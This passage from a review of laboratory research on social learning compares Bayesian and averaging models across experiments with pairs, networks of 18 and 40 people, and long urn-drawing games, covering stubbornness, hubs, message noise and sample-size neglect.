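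A subject who disagrees with a single partner also has no good way to tell which of them made a mistake. People who saw only their own signals were right 62% of the time on average, so copying one of them would not improve anybody's accuracy. If people guessed independently, the majority of three would be right about 68% of the time and the majority of seven about 75%. A subject who disagrees with three or seven others can therefore reasonably suspect that the mistake is their own.

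This would also explain why people in groups gained from seeing others' choices without the difficult reasoning that the Bayesian benchmark requires. Following a clear majority when their own evidence was close would have been enough, so they did not need to work out what a neighbour's third guess implied about that neighbour's balls. A pair has no majority to follow, so its members can learn from each other only by copying or by interpreting the pattern of the other's guesses over time, and Evdokimov and Garfagnini's subjects were bad at interpreting that pattern.

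The two experiments differed in other ways, including their subjects and procedures, and neither compared pairs with larger groups. Group size is therefore a plausible but untested explanation. A direct test would put groups of two, three and four through the same 20 rounds. If larger groups do better because they can form a majority, most of the gain should appear between two and three, since three is the smallest group in which a person can be outvoted.

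## Larger networks of 18 and 40 people (2023 to 2026)

In the smaller complete networks, it was unclear whether people who ended with the wrong answer had made random errors or were sticking to their own signal. Larger groups make it easier to tell. Someone who sees seventeen other first guesses usually has very strong evidence, so a person who holds out against it for many rounds is not just making random errors.

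### Seven networks of eighteen

In *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, Agranov and colleagues report 410 games with 833 people at four universities in the United States and Israel. Each person received one signal that was 70% accurate, and saw a picture of the whole network and a record of their neighbours' guesses. Everyone then guessed each round until nobody had changed their guess for three rounds. From round 50 on, each round had a one-half chance of being the last. Pay depended on one random round of one random game, with $20 for a correct guess and $5 for a wrong one.

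Participants in each session played ten games on one of seven networks. A *clique* here is a group in which everyone sees everyone else, and a *hub* is a person who sees all the others in a network where nobody else does. All links work in both directions.

| Network | Who sees whom |
|---|---|
| Complete | All 18 people see one another |
| Star | The other 17 people see only the hub |
| Connected spokes | The other 17 people form separate groups of three or four, and see the hub and their own group |
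| One gatekeeper | The hub belongs to a clique of nine, and nine leaves see only the hub |
| Core and periphery | Each member of a clique of nine also sees one leaf of their own |
| Two cliques, one link | One member of each clique of nine sees one member of the other |
| Two cliques, three links | One member of a clique of nine sees three members of the other |

A majority of the 18 signals points to the true state about 94% of the time and to the wrong one about 2% of the time. The signals split evenly in the remaining 4%. Agranov and colleagues count a guess as correct if it matches the majority of signals. They exclude even splits and games in which someone was still changing their guess after round 50, which leaves 362 games.

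They measure success with a *learning index*, which compares the number of correct guesses in a round with the number of correct signals:

- If there are more correct guesses than correct signals, the index is the increase divided by the number of wrong signals.
- If there are fewer, the index is the decrease divided by the number of correct signals, with a minus sign.

Suppose 12 people receive correct signals and 6 receive wrong ones. If 14 people end on the correct guess, the index is the increase of 2 divided by the 6 wrong signals, or 1/3. If only 10 do, the index is the decrease of 2 divided by the 12 correct signals, expressed as a negative number, or −1/6. The index is 1 when everyone ends on the correct guess and 0 when as many people end on the correct guess as received correct signals. It doesn't show who changed their mind. It is 1/3 if only two people with wrong signals switch,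 and also if all six switch while four people with correct signals switch to the wrong guess.

### Holding out against seventeen others

On the complete network, Bayesians and averagers would all guess correctly from round two on. In the real groups, the majority was right in 37 of 38 games, and the exception was a game where the signals had split ten to eight. But the groups were rarely unanimous. The learning index was about 0.5 in round two when at least 12 signals were correct and about 0.3 when only 10 or 11 were, and rose only modestly after that. Fewer than 87% of final guesses were correct, so a typical group still had two or three dissenters at the end.

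Most of these dissenters had started in the minority. People whose first guess agreed with the majority kept it in round two 98% of the time. Agranov and colleagues report that people whose first guess was in the minority switched in 126 of 203 cases, or 62%. If six people are in the minority and each switches independently with that probability, all six will switch about 6% of the time.

People responded to the strength of the evidence, but much too weakly. The regressions imply that a person in the minority on the complete network switched about half the time when the minority was eight of the eighteen first guesses, and about 80% of the time when it was only two. About 8% of first guesses contradicted the person's own signal, so it was reasonable to discount other people's guesses somewhat. Even allowing for that, someone in a minority of eight should think the majority has about a 78%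 chance of being right. For someone in a minority of two, the odds that the majority is right are about 16,000 to 1, yet roughly one in five kept their guess.

Unlike people in a queue, participants had many rounds in which to reconsider, but few changed their guess later. After round four, 84% of them changed their guess in at most two of their ten games. Across all seven networks, the average learning index barely rose, from 0.40 in rounds 15 to 24 to 0.41 after round 34.

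### When is it best to copy a neighbour?

On the other six networks, most people see only part of the group and have to learn about the rest through their neighbours. Under certain conditions, a Bayesian can do this from round three on without any calculation, by copying one neighbour's most recent guess.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues stated that this is best whenever the neighbour sees everyone you see and at least one more person. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024), in *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, showed that this condition is too weak. The neighbour must also see everyone whom each of your other neighbours sees, and at least one more person than each of them does. At most one neighbour can meet this stricter condition.

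In their proof, the better-informed neighbour has seen everything that you and your other neighbours have seen, and so can work out each of your neighbours' next guesses before they make it. When making their last guess, this neighbour already knew everything you know at the start of the new round, so you lose nothing by copying that guess.

Without the extra condition, news can reach you and the better-informed neighbour at the same moment. In one counterexample, nine people each have a signal that is 70% accurate. Persons 1 to 4 draw green balls and persons 5 to 9 draw red ones. Person 1 sees persons 2, 3 and 5. Person 3 also sees persons 2 and 5, as well as person 4, so under the original condition person 1 should copy person 3. But person 5 also sees persons 6 to 9, whom neither person 1 nor person 3 can see.

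In round two everyone keeps their first guess. Person 5 stays with red despite seeing green guesses from persons 1 and 3, so at least three of persons 6 to 9 must have drawn red. Person 1 learns this at the start of round three and should now give red a probability of 133/226, or about 59%. Person 3's last guess was green because person 3 made it before this information was available, so person 1 would be wrong to copy it.

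In the earlier experiment by Chandrasekhar and colleagues, the correction changes the advice for only one position in the three networks, and none of their results depend on it. In the networks of 18 that have a hub, the corrected condition implies that everyone else should copy the hub. Leaves in the core-and-periphery network should copy their core member, and most people in the two-clique networks should copy the member linked to the other clique.

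### Few people copied when it meant switching

When people already agreed with the neighbour they should copy, they kept their guess in round three at least 94% of the time. This shows little, because copying that neighbour didn't require them to change their guess. The last column of the table shows what people did when they disagreed with that neighbour.

| Network | Switched in round two when in the minority | Copied the better-informed neighbour in round three when they disagreed |
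|---|---|---|
| Complete | 62% | |
| Star | 48% (hub only) | 46% |
| Connected spokes | 54% | 36% |
| One gatekeeper | 35% | 43% (leaves), 29% (clique) |
| Core and periphery | 58% | 60% (leaves) |
| Two cliques, one link | 57% | 21% |
| Two cliques, three links | 54% | 25% |

Perhaps people were right not to trust the hub. Hubs whose first guess was in the minority often kept it, as people on the complete network did, and a leaf can't tell whether the hub is being stubborn.

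Suppose a leaf on the star and the hub start with opposite guesses, and the hub repeats its guess in round two. Their two signals cancel out, so the leaf can learn only from the hub's repeated guess. If hubs repeat their guesses as often as the real ones did, they will repeat a correct guess about 95% of the time and a wrong one about 54% of the time. The hub's guess is then right with a probability of 0.95/(0.95 + 0.54), or about 64%. The leaf should still copy it, though the advantage is much smaller than among perfect Bayesians.

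Agranov and colleagues made a similar calculation for the other networks with a hub. They found only one situation in which the hubs' stubbornness justified not copying them. A clique member in the one-gatekeeper network should not copy the gatekeeper if the gatekeeper hasn't switched and at most one other clique member started with the gatekeeper's guess. So people had some reason to distrust hubs, but they did so far more than was justified.

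Participants paid attention to whether the hub seemed open to persuasion. A hub who switches in round two has almost certainly seen a majority for the other colour, so everyone should follow. Leaves who disagreed with the hub were more likely to copy the hub after such a switch, but only by roughly ten percentage points. Clique members in networks with a hub responded to the same cue, and also copied the hub more often when most of the people they could see agreed with it.

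On networks with a hub, these two errors reinforce each other, because the hub often fails to report the majority and the others often fail to follow when it does. This may help explain why groups on the three networks with a hub did not do better when more of the signals were correct, although groups on the complete network and on the networks with large cliques but no hub did. The groups with a hub matched those on the complete network when only 10 or 11 signals were correct, but fell well behind them when 14 or more were.

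Agranov and colleagues attribute this partly to the hubs, whose final accuracy did not depend on how lopsided the first guesses were. They suggest that people on the complete network feel watched by others who can all see the same majority, whereas nobody can check the hub. Their direct test of this idea was inconclusive. The evidence about hubs is also thin, because hubs started in a clear minority only 56 times. They switched in 31 of those cases.

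*Information Aggregation on Networks*, an undated set of slides by Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, uses part of the data to show how much depended on the hub. When the hub's own signal was correct, 79% of final guesses were correct and the consensus rate was 83%. When it was wrong, the figures were 66% and 78%. If the participants were Bayesian, the hub's signal would hardly matter, because it was only one of eighteen.

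### A hub without a signal

If hubs hold on to their own signal, they might do better without one. Agranov and colleagues tested this with 120 students at Ohio State University, who replayed the games on the one-gatekeeper network. The gatekeeper received no signal, and everyone knew this. Everyone else received the same signal as the person in that position in the original game.

This change would not make Bayesians less accurate. Seventeen signals can never tie, and an eighteenth can at most turn a lead of one into a tie. If people toss a coin to break ties, the majority is right about 96% of the time with either 17 or 18 signals.

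The real groups improved.

| Outcome | Gatekeeper with a signal | Gatekeeper without a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone ended correct | 12% | 19% |
| Most people ended wrong | 12% | 7% |
| Learning index below zero | 22% | 9% |

Gatekeepers whose first guess was in the minority now switched 90% of the time, up from 59%. Those whose first guess agreed with the majority became less reliable, falling from 100% to 90%, though that difference could be due to chance.

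The others also copied more, by about 14 percentage points among those who disagreed with the gatekeeper in round two. The increase was about 15 points for leaves and 34 points for clique members who were also outnumbered among the people they could see. Clique members whose neighbours mostly agreed with them copied as rarely as before. The harm that a wrong signal did to its recipient's own final guess fell by almost half.

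The change in copying is good evidence that trust matters, because the leaves' own evidence was the same in both versions. The leaves seem to have understood that a gatekeeper with no signal has no opinion of their own to defend. The comparison is weaker because the original games took place in laboratories and the new ones online. When Agranov and colleagues ran the same network in both settings, the online groups did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

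Even so, only about one group in five reached the unanimous correct answer that Bayesians would have reached by round three. Removing one person's signal made that person a better source of information, but the other seventeen could still stick to their own signals.

### Failures that Bayesians would share

Some networks can lead even perfect Bayesians to the wrong answer. Suppose that in the core-and-periphery network six of the nine core members draw the wrong colour, while the other three and all nine leaves draw the right one. The signals favour the right answer by twelve to six, but everyone ends up wrong:

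1. After round one, each core member sees six wrong guesses and three right ones in the core, plus one right guess from their own leaf. The wrong colour leads by six to four, so all nine choose it in round two.
2. They would have done so whatever their leaf had drawn. Their second guesses therefore tell the rest of the core nothing about the leaves.
3. In round three the leaves copy their core members, as they should, because each leaf knows only two first guesses.

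Nobody has made a mistake here, because each core member sees only one of the nine leaves, which together hold enough evidence to overturn the core's majority. Agranov and colleagues put the chance of this kind of failure in this network, including cases with other splits, at about 2.35%.

The two-clique networks can fail in a similar way, though with a probability of at most 0.69% for one link and 0.98% for three. A more common problem is that the two cliques have opposite majorities. The people who link them, the *connectors*, must then work out which majority is larger, although they can only say red or green. Bayesians can usually do this by noticing how long the other connector keeps repeating the same guess. A connector with a narrow majority would soon switch, so each repetition suggests a wider one.

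Real connectors did not seem to reason this way. When they disagreed in round two, those who later switched did not improve their accuracy.

The slides by Agranov and colleagues describe two games on the two-clique network with one link. In both, 12 of the 18 signals were correct, including those of both connectors. In one game, each clique had six correct signals. One clique ended with all nine guesses correct, and the other ended with six correct, the same as its number of correct signals. In the other game, one clique had eight correct signals and the other had four. The stronger clique ended with seven correct guesses, and all nine people in the weaker clique ended wrong. That game's learning index was −5/12 (about −0.42), and its consensus rate was 61%.

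Bayesians would have solved that second game quickly. If the first guesses matched the signals, the connector in the weaker clique saw five guesses for each colour, counting the other connector's. When the other connector repeated the correct guess in round two, the weaker clique's connector could infer that the stronger clique probably leaned that way too. That connector should have settled on the right answer in round three, and the other eight members of the weaker clique should have copied it in round four. The failure therefore came from how people played, although it looks like an effect of the network.

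The shape of the network still clearly affected results. In the core-and-periphery network, groups rarely failed unless the core's majority was narrow or wrong, the cases where the theory predicts problems. In the one-gatekeeper network, which has a clique of the same size, results hardly depended on the clique's signals. Groups with two cliques often failed when the cliques' majorities conflicted. Such conflicts were impossible when at least 14 of the 18 signals were correct, and groups with large cliques and no hub then did as well as those on the complete network.

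These limits can't explain the failures on the complete network or on those with a hub. Agranov and colleagues point out in a 2025 version of the paper that Bayesians would learn quickly on these networks unless the signals split evenly.

### Forty people

*Learning in Networks* (Choi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used the largest groups, with 40 people in each network. Signals were again 70% accurate, and links were one-way, so a person could watch someone who did not watch them. One network had random links, another consisted of groups with many internal links, and a "royal family" network had a hierarchy. With this many signals, the majority signal matches the true state more than 99% of the time.

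According to Agranov and colleagues, no group of 40 ended with everyone correct. In 26% of games, fewer people ended with the correct answer than had received correct signals. Between 25% and 30% of subjects never went against their initial signal, compared with 3% to 16% in the networks of 18. As in the smaller networks, most learning took place in the first few rounds.

Group size helps explain why no group was fully correct. If each person independently had a 90% chance of ending correct, all 18 people in a smaller network would be correct in about 15% of games, but all 40 in a larger one would be correct in only 1.5%. It is more worrying that in 26% of games, people as a group would have done better to ignore one another.

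*Learning in Networks* concludes that averaging fits the results much better than the Bayesian model does. The evidence for this is mainly outcomes for whole groups, where averaging is hard to tell apart from stubbornness because both can leave a group stuck well short of the Bayesian prediction. Seeing which rule people followed requires looking at individual decisions.

### Why neither rule fits

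The games with 18 people allow a direct comparison of the two rules. Agranov and colleagues looked at 462 round-three decisions for which both rules made a clear prediction. Each was made by someone who had more than one neighbour and whose choices in the first two rounds fit both rules.

| Who would switch in this position | Share of people who switched |
|---|---|
| Neither Bayesians nor averagers | 1.8% |
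| Averagers only | 5.1% |
| Bayesians only | 32.8% |
| Both | 42.1% |

People almost never switched when only averaging implied that they should. They responded much more to the Bayesian reasons for switching, which is surprising given how well averaging had done in earlier comparisons. But even when both rules implied that they should switch, most people didn't.

A test over whole games also suggests that averaging predicts behavior well mainly when it requires people to keep their initial answer. If clique members with no links outside their clique are averagers, they should adopt the clique's first-round majority answer in round two and keep it. Those who started in the majority did so 96% of the time, compared with only 50% for those who started in the minority.

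Several amended versions of the two rules also fail. A mix of Bayesians and averagers, like the one Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimated, can't explain the results because both types would follow the local majority in round two. Random mistakes can't explain them either, because they would be equally common among people who saw the same guesses. On the complete network, everyone sees the same eighteen first guesses, but people in the minority went against the majority 38% of the time, while people in the majority did so only 2% of the time.

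The model from the three-person experiments, in which costlier mistakes are rarer, also predicts too few errors by people who are almost certain of the answer. If a correct guess pays 1, the 8% error rate in first guesses implies a β of about 6 in the model's formula. With that β, such people should err about 0.2% of the time, but those in a minority of two erred about a hundred times as often.

Giving one's own guess extra weight in the average is a more promising idea, since it would make people slow to switch, but the evidence is against a fixed weight. With a fixed weight, each person should switch whenever the opposing majority exceeds their own fixed threshold. Agranov and colleagues could check this for 398 people, and only 65 behaved consistently with any threshold, though one careless guess is enough to fail the test. Stronger evidence is that people's trust in a neighbour depended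 on what that neighbour did and knew. They copied a hub more often after seeing the hub switch, or after learning that the hub had no signal.

Grimm and Mengel's version, in which people rely more on their own signal when their neighbours can see one another, predicts that people on the complete network will switch less readily than hubs. They switched slightly more often, 62% of the time against 55% for hubs, but with only 56 cases for the hubs, this difference could easily be chance. The rule fits the star less well. None of the hub's neighbours there can see one another, so the rule predicts that the hub will always follow the majority in round two, but hubs in the minority did so in only 10 of 21 cases.

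Agranov and colleagues suggest three kinds of model that might do better. The first adds extra types to the mixture of Bayesians and averagers. The second is an averaging rule that gives extra weight to a person's own last guess and to a well-placed neighbour who has been willing to switch. The third keeps Bayesian reasoning but adds a cost for changing one's guess. If a correct guess is worth 1 and switching costs c, a person will switch only when the probability of the other colour exceeds (1 + c)/2. If c is 0.4, for example, they must be more than 70% sure.

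A fixed cost of changing one's guess can't explain the most stubborn people, since holding out against sixteen others would require a cost almost as large as the prize. Agranov and colleagues therefore let the cost depend on the strength of the evidence. The gatekeepers without a signal are also hard to explain this way. They had made a first guess too, and changing it should have cost them as much as anyone else, but they changed it nine times out of ten when the majority disagreed. People seem to have been more attached to their private signal than to their first guess.

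## Why the gap persists as evidence accumulates

By round 20 of Agranov and colleagues' experiment, people in some groups of eight could see 152 balls on their screens, yet a typical group still had about one dissenter. Outside the laboratory, people who reason perfectly can have good reasons to keep disagreeing, but the urn task removes most of those reasons.

Different priors probably don't explain why the gap persists in the urn task. The coin toss gives everyone an even prior, and the evidence would soon outweigh a private hunch anyway. A subject who began 90% sure of the red urn should switch to the green urn once six more green balls than red had been drawn.

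Doubt about the accuracy of the signals is harder to overcome. Suppose two people watch a long series of draws in which 60% of the balls are red, but someone may have swapped the labels on the urns. One person puts the chance of a swap at 1% and the other at 60%. After enough draws, both know that most of the balls in the urn are red, but more draws cannot show whether its label is right. One therefore remains 99% confident that it is the urn labelled red, and the other 40%. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) cites a related 2016 model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in which people with different priors each expect to learn the truth from public signals but expect that others will not. Subjects in the urn experiments have little reason for such doubts because the instructions give the exact contents of both urns.

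### Messages that change on the way

Jackson and colleagues' own explanation works even if everyone has the same prior and uses Bayes' rule perfectly. In their model, people hear about the state through chains of word of mouth, and a message can flip at each step. If it flips with probability μ in either direction, then after T steps it is right with probability

(1 + (1 − 2μ)^T)/2

With μ at 10%, a message is right 82% of the time after two steps, 55% after ten and 51% after twenty. A person who knows the error rates can still learn from long chains by listening to more sources, but at these rates each extra step raises the number of sources needed by about 56%.

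The problem arises when people are slightly unsure whether errors favour one side. If someone hears from a vast number of sources, each twenty steps away, about 51% of the messages might favour red. If errors in both directions have a 10% chance at each step, the urn is red. But a green urn would produce the same 51% if green messages turn red about 10.5% of the time and red ones turn green 10% of the time. With more sources, the person would know the percentage more precisely but still not know which explanation is right. The problem is much smaller at a distance of two steps. If 82% of the messages favour red, the urn must be red, because a green urn could produce at most 75% as long as messages are more likely to survive a step than to flip.

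People close to the sources can therefore learn the state, but distant people stay near their prior no matter how many sources they have. Jackson and colleagues prove that even a very small uncertainty about the relative error rates has this effect if the chains are long enough. Long chains occur in practice. They cite a study of online memes in which people reposted one meme more than 470,000 times, with a mutation rate of about 11%.

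This is a serious rival explanation for disagreement about diets or politics, but a weak one for the urn experiments. Agranov and colleagues' subjects saw the balls or the others' guesses directly. The two colours were also symmetric, so subjects had no obvious reason to think people misread green more often than red. If errors are equally likely in both directions and people know it, they can still learn the state from enough sources.

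### Doubt about other people's reasoning

When signals are hidden, subjects may also disagree because they doubt others' reasoning, which can stop them from copying a better-informed neighbour. But such doubt cannot explain why Agranov and colleagues' subjects disagreed even when they saw everyone's signals and nobody's guesses.

People do not seem to doubt one another much by default. Evdokimov and Garfagnini used subjects' estimates of a partner's belief to infer how strongly subjects thought the partner reacted to each new ball. In the basic version, subjects on average seemed to think their partner reacted almost exactly as strongly as a Bayesian would, although they themselves reacted about a quarter as strongly. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.94 times the Bayesian reaction. Subjects' answers about their partners were also much noisier than those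 about their own beliefs. In 13% of cases where they favoured an urn themselves, they thought their partner favoured the other one, although both had seen the same balls.

Doubt could still explain why some people made little use of others' guesses to check their own counting. One of Agranov and colleagues' subjects ignored the guesses because the other players didn't know the answer either. Another pointed out that the others had the same information, which is what a Bayesian would think. More than two-thirds of the people who considered the guesses redundant had scored well on a reasoning test.

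### Errors when the tally is close

People made errors mainly when the tally was close. Accidental button presses alone would have produced as many errors with a lopsided tally as with a close one. The table shows how often people in groups of eight guessed the leading colour.

| Lead of one colour over the other | Saw everyone's signals | Saw everyone's signals and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 14 balls or fewer | 73% | 79% |
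| 15 to 26 balls | 81% | 87% |
| More than 26 balls | 86% | 90% |

Agranov and colleagues point out that this pattern fits models in which people make fewer errors when errors cost more, such as the quantal response model from the three-person networks. It also fits models of perception in which similar quantities are hard to tell apart.

The last two rows are a problem for the first kind of model if people judge the probabilities correctly. A lead of 15 already makes the odds more than 400 to 1, so a guess against the tally is almost certain to be wrong, and a larger lead barely increases the expected loss from it. Errors should therefore stop falling beyond that lead, but among people who saw only the balls they fell by another five percentage points. This evidence is not decisive, because the largest leads occur late in the game, when some people may have been trying harder. One subject,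 for example, described dividing each colour's total by 152 just before the final guess.

Some people may not have used the balls at all. Agranov and colleagues estimated how strongly each person's guesses responded to the evidence, both among people who saw only their own balls and among those who saw everyone's. For around a quarter of each set, the estimate was statistically compatible with no response. Written answers from subjects who could also see others' choices suggest why. One wrote that they chose at random, and another thought no strategy could help because each urn had a 50% chance of being chosen whatever balls came out. The second subject understood the prior but did not see that they should update it after seeing the balls.

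If a quarter of people guess at random, they follow the tally half the time. To produce the averages in the middle column, the other three-quarters must follow it about 81% of the time when it is close, 92% with a lead of 15 to 26, and 98% with a larger lead. On these assumptions, most subjects come very close to the Bayesian benchmark when the evidence is overwhelming, and most of the late dissent comes from a minority who ignore it. But the assumptions may understate how much the minority responds to the evidence, since a person whose response is too weak to measure is not necessarily guessing at random.

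### Differences in ability

Agranov and colleagues gave their subjects six reasoning problems, three on completing visual patterns and three on rotating cubes. High scorers, who solved more than half, were about 9% more likely to guess the urn correctly, whether or not they could see others' choices. When the tally was lopsided, high scorers came very close to the Bayesian benchmark, but some still made many mistakes when it was close. In the version with visible choices, about a quarter of high scorers were estimated to follow the tally more than 90% of the time, whether it was close or lopsided, compared with 7% of low scorers.

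People with low scores could still learn from others. In the version with visible choices, low scorers who relied more than the median low scorer on others' guesses in close cases were right 86% of the time, while the other low scorers were right 70% of the time. Among high scorers, the figures were 91% and 81%. Attention may explain some of this difference, since people who watch others' guesses closely probably watch the balls closely too.

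Differences in ability can also keep people's probabilities apart indefinitely. Besides under-reacting to new balls, Evdokimov and Garfagnini's subjects kept only about 95% of their previous log-odds each time a ball appeared, according to the regressions. This second error did not clearly depend on their test scores. As someone becomes more confident, the 5% that they lose grows, until it cancels out what a typical new ball adds. With balls that are two-thirds accurate, this happens when

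0.05 × log-odds = weight on a new ball × ln(2)/3

The right-hand side is the average amount that a new ball adds, because two out of three balls add ln(2), about 0.69, and the third subtracts the same amount. For the average subject, who gave a ball about 25% of its proper weight, the estimated balance is at log-odds of about 1.2, or a probability of 76%. It is about 88% for someone with a perfect test score and about 58% for someone who scored zero. These figures are approximate, especially the last, because the estimated weight for people who scored zero is barely distinguishable from zero. But if the pattern continued, a person with a perfect score and a person who scored zero would stay about 30 percentage points apart, however many balls they saw together.

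People who are 58% and 88% confident in the same urn should both still guess it, though. To explain why some people guess the other one, we need either errors or a reason why a large tally doesn't persuade them.

### A model with three parameters

Agranov and colleagues propose a model that combines noisy guessing with a specific error about sample size. The chance that a person chooses red is

1 / (1 + exp(−(βS + γA)))

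where

S = (red balls − green balls) / n^ψ

Here n is the number of balls the person has seen, and A is the last guess of one randomly chosen group member (+1 for red, −1 for green). β measures how strongly people respond to the balls, and γ measures how strongly they respond to the sampled guess. If people cannot see others' guesses, γ is zero.

The parameter ψ controls how much people discount a lead when it comes from a larger sample. If ψ is 0, only the lead matters, as Bayesian theory requires. If ψ is 1, only the share of red balls matters, so a person finds six reds out of ten as convincing as sixty out of a hundred. If ψ is one half, S is the lead divided by the standard deviation expected from the same number of fair coin flips. That would be a sensible way to test whether a coin is fair, but people here are judging between two urns, neither of which is half red.

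The idea comes from earlier work in psychology by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1992 that people respond too much to how lopsided a sample is and too little to how large it is. Agranov and colleagues illustrate this with a sample of two red balls and a sample of 102 red and 100 green balls. Red leads by two in both, but people find the first sample more convincing. Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review of research on probabilistic reasoning describes people who rely on the share of signals of each kind rather than the number. Agranov and colleagues estimate ψ from the data instead of setting it to 1, which they treat as the usual assumption in this literature.

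| What subjects saw | β | γ | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own signals only | 1.05 | | 0.52 |
| Everyone's signals | 1.02 | | 0.57 |
| Own signals and others' choices | 1.27 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Everyone's signals and choices | 1.27 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

All four estimates of ψ are between 0.52 and 0.63, and they are precise enough to rule out both 0 and 1 within the model. People take account of sample size, but they discount a lead heavily when it comes from a large sample. The estimates for people who saw everyone's signals imply that 80% would choose red after two red balls, but only 52% would after 102 red balls and 100 green.

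The sampled guess matters most when the tally is tied. If the tally is tied and the balls are visible, a person chooses red 66% of the time after sampling a red guess and 34% after sampling a green one. When one color has a large lead, the choice depends mostly on the balls. The model therefore reproduces the finding that people mainly consult others in close cases, without assuming that they decide when to consult them.

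### How many balls would agreement take?

Agranov and colleagues do not work out how long agreement would take, but their estimates allow a rough calculation. Suppose exactly 60% of the balls are red and people see everyone's balls but not their guesses, so that β = 1.018, ψ = 0.570 and γ = 0. The lead is then 0.2n, and βS is

1.018 × 0.2n / n^0.57 = 0.2036 × n^0.43

After 8 balls this is about 0.50, so 62% of people choose red. After 152 balls it is about 1.77, and 85% do. At that rate, if the eight members of a group guess independently, all eight choose red only about 28% of the time. The group would need about 1,400 balls for 99% of people to choose red. A Bayesian needs about 57 balls to be 99% sure, and would choose red as soon as red was ahead.

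Progress is slow because the exponent, 1 − ψ, is 0.43. The group needs about five times as many balls to double βS, whereas a Bayesian would need twice as many to double the log-odds. If ψ were 1, the exponent would be zero and the share choosing red would never rise.

Visible choices help only up to a point. The estimates for people who saw everyone's balls and guesses imply that about 89% would choose red after 152 balls, once the copying had settled down. With separate estimates of β and γ for high and low scorers, the figures would be about 93% and 85%. A group of eight high scorers would be unanimous only about 58% of the time, again treating their guesses as independent. By this calculation, choosing high scorers would reduce the gap but not close it.

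### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Perhaps people infer too little from strong evidence in general, whether it comes from one signal or many. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) tested how people respond to single signals of very different strengths. They quote Benjamin's conclusion that "Underinference is by far the dominant direction of bias". But in the single-signal experiments he reviewed, the signal's accuracy was never below 60%. Augenblick and colleagues suspected that people would infer too much from weaker signals.

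They argue that people usually know which conclusion a piece of evidence supports but are less sure how strong it is. People make a rough estimate of its strength and, knowing it is rough, shift it towards a typical value. This makes weak evidence seem stronger than it is and strong evidence seem weaker.

In one experiment, 500 people saw a card from one of two decks and stated the probability of each deck. The accuracy of the card ranged from just over 50% to about 95%. In an earlier version of the article, Augenblick and colleagues estimated that people perceive a card's log-odds as

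0.88 × (true log-odds)^0.76

By this formula, people treat very weak cards as about twice as strong as they are, and a 95% card as if it were 88% accurate. They switch from overreacting to underreacting at an accuracy of about 64%, and they read a 60% signal about right. Similarly, when 500 basketball fans judged how much a basket changed a team's chances of winning, they reacted too strongly to early baskets and too weakly to late ones.

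Misjudging single balls is therefore unlikely to explain the gap in the twenty-round experiment, because each ball was 60% accurate. Nor would it be enough if people added up the balls correctly and then misjudged the total. A lead of 30 balls is worth log-odds of about 12. The formula turns this into 5.9, which still makes the leading colour more than 99% likely. (This stretches the formula well beyond the strongest card, whose log-odds were about 3.)

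In another part of the card experiment, people gave three cards less weight than a single card that should have led to the same probability. This suggests that the number of signals affects how much weight people give them. However, everyone saw the single cards first, so a change over the course of the experiment could also explain the difference.

Two other papers try to explain such errors by what people pay attention to. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, propose that people simplify a problem by focusing on its most noticeable features and then process the simplified version imprecisely. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* presents a model in which people start from the strength that evidence has usually had in their experience and adjust only partly for the features they notice. In the urn task, people may be neglecting the sample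 size. If they mainly notice that about 60% of the balls are red, a sample of 152 balls will look much like a sample of 40.

### Which explanations fit the data?

Several of these explanations predict similar behaviour by the end of the game. The next table compares five of them, again assuming that exactly 60% of the balls are red and that people cannot see others' guesses. Each calculation starts with 62% of people choosing red after 8 balls.

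| Assumption | 8 balls | 152 balls | 1,400 balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone discounts all evidence by the same proportion | 62% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Everyone responds only to the share of red balls | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Everyone discounts large samples, with ψ = 0.57 | 62% | 85% | 99% |
| Everyone judges the probabilities correctly but makes fewer errors when errors cost more | 62% | 83% | 83% |
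| A quarter guess at random, and the rest discount all evidence by the same proportion | 62% | 88% | 88% |

The 86% observed with leads of more than 26 balls rules out the first two assumptions. If people under-reacted uniformly, they could make many errors early on, but the errors should have almost disappeared by round 20. If people attended only to the share, they would not have improved at all.

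The other three assumptions all come within a few points of the observed figure, so the average at the end of the game cannot distinguish between them. A better test is to compare the same lead in samples of different sizes. If people discount large samples, about 78% should follow a lead of ten after 40 balls but only 64% after 152. The last two assumptions predict no difference, because under both, people respond only to the lead.

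Agranov and colleagues' estimate of ψ draws partly on such comparisons, but it also depends on the shape of their formula. If a quarter of people ignore the balls, the average response will level off at large leads. In a model that assumes everyone responds alike, this may look like a discount on large samples. For the version with visible choices, they also compared how well the lead and the share of red balls each predicted guesses. The share predicted 72% correctly and the lead 71%, so the data only slightly favour an effect of sample size.

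The individual results are better evidence that people differ. High scorers nearly matched the Bayesian benchmark with large leads, which would be surprising if everyone discounted large samples as heavily as the average estimate implies. But Agranov and colleagues found no difference in ψ between high and low scorers, so the discount does not seem to come only from low scorers. Both explanations may be partly right, and re-estimating ψ without the people who hardly responded to the balls would help show how much each contributes.

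A longer game would also help distinguish discounting of large samples from random guessing. After 1,400 balls, a group that only discounted large samples would be close to unanimous, while a group in which a quarter of the members guessed at random would be no closer to unanimity than before. With eight people each drawing one ball per round, that would take about 175 rounds.
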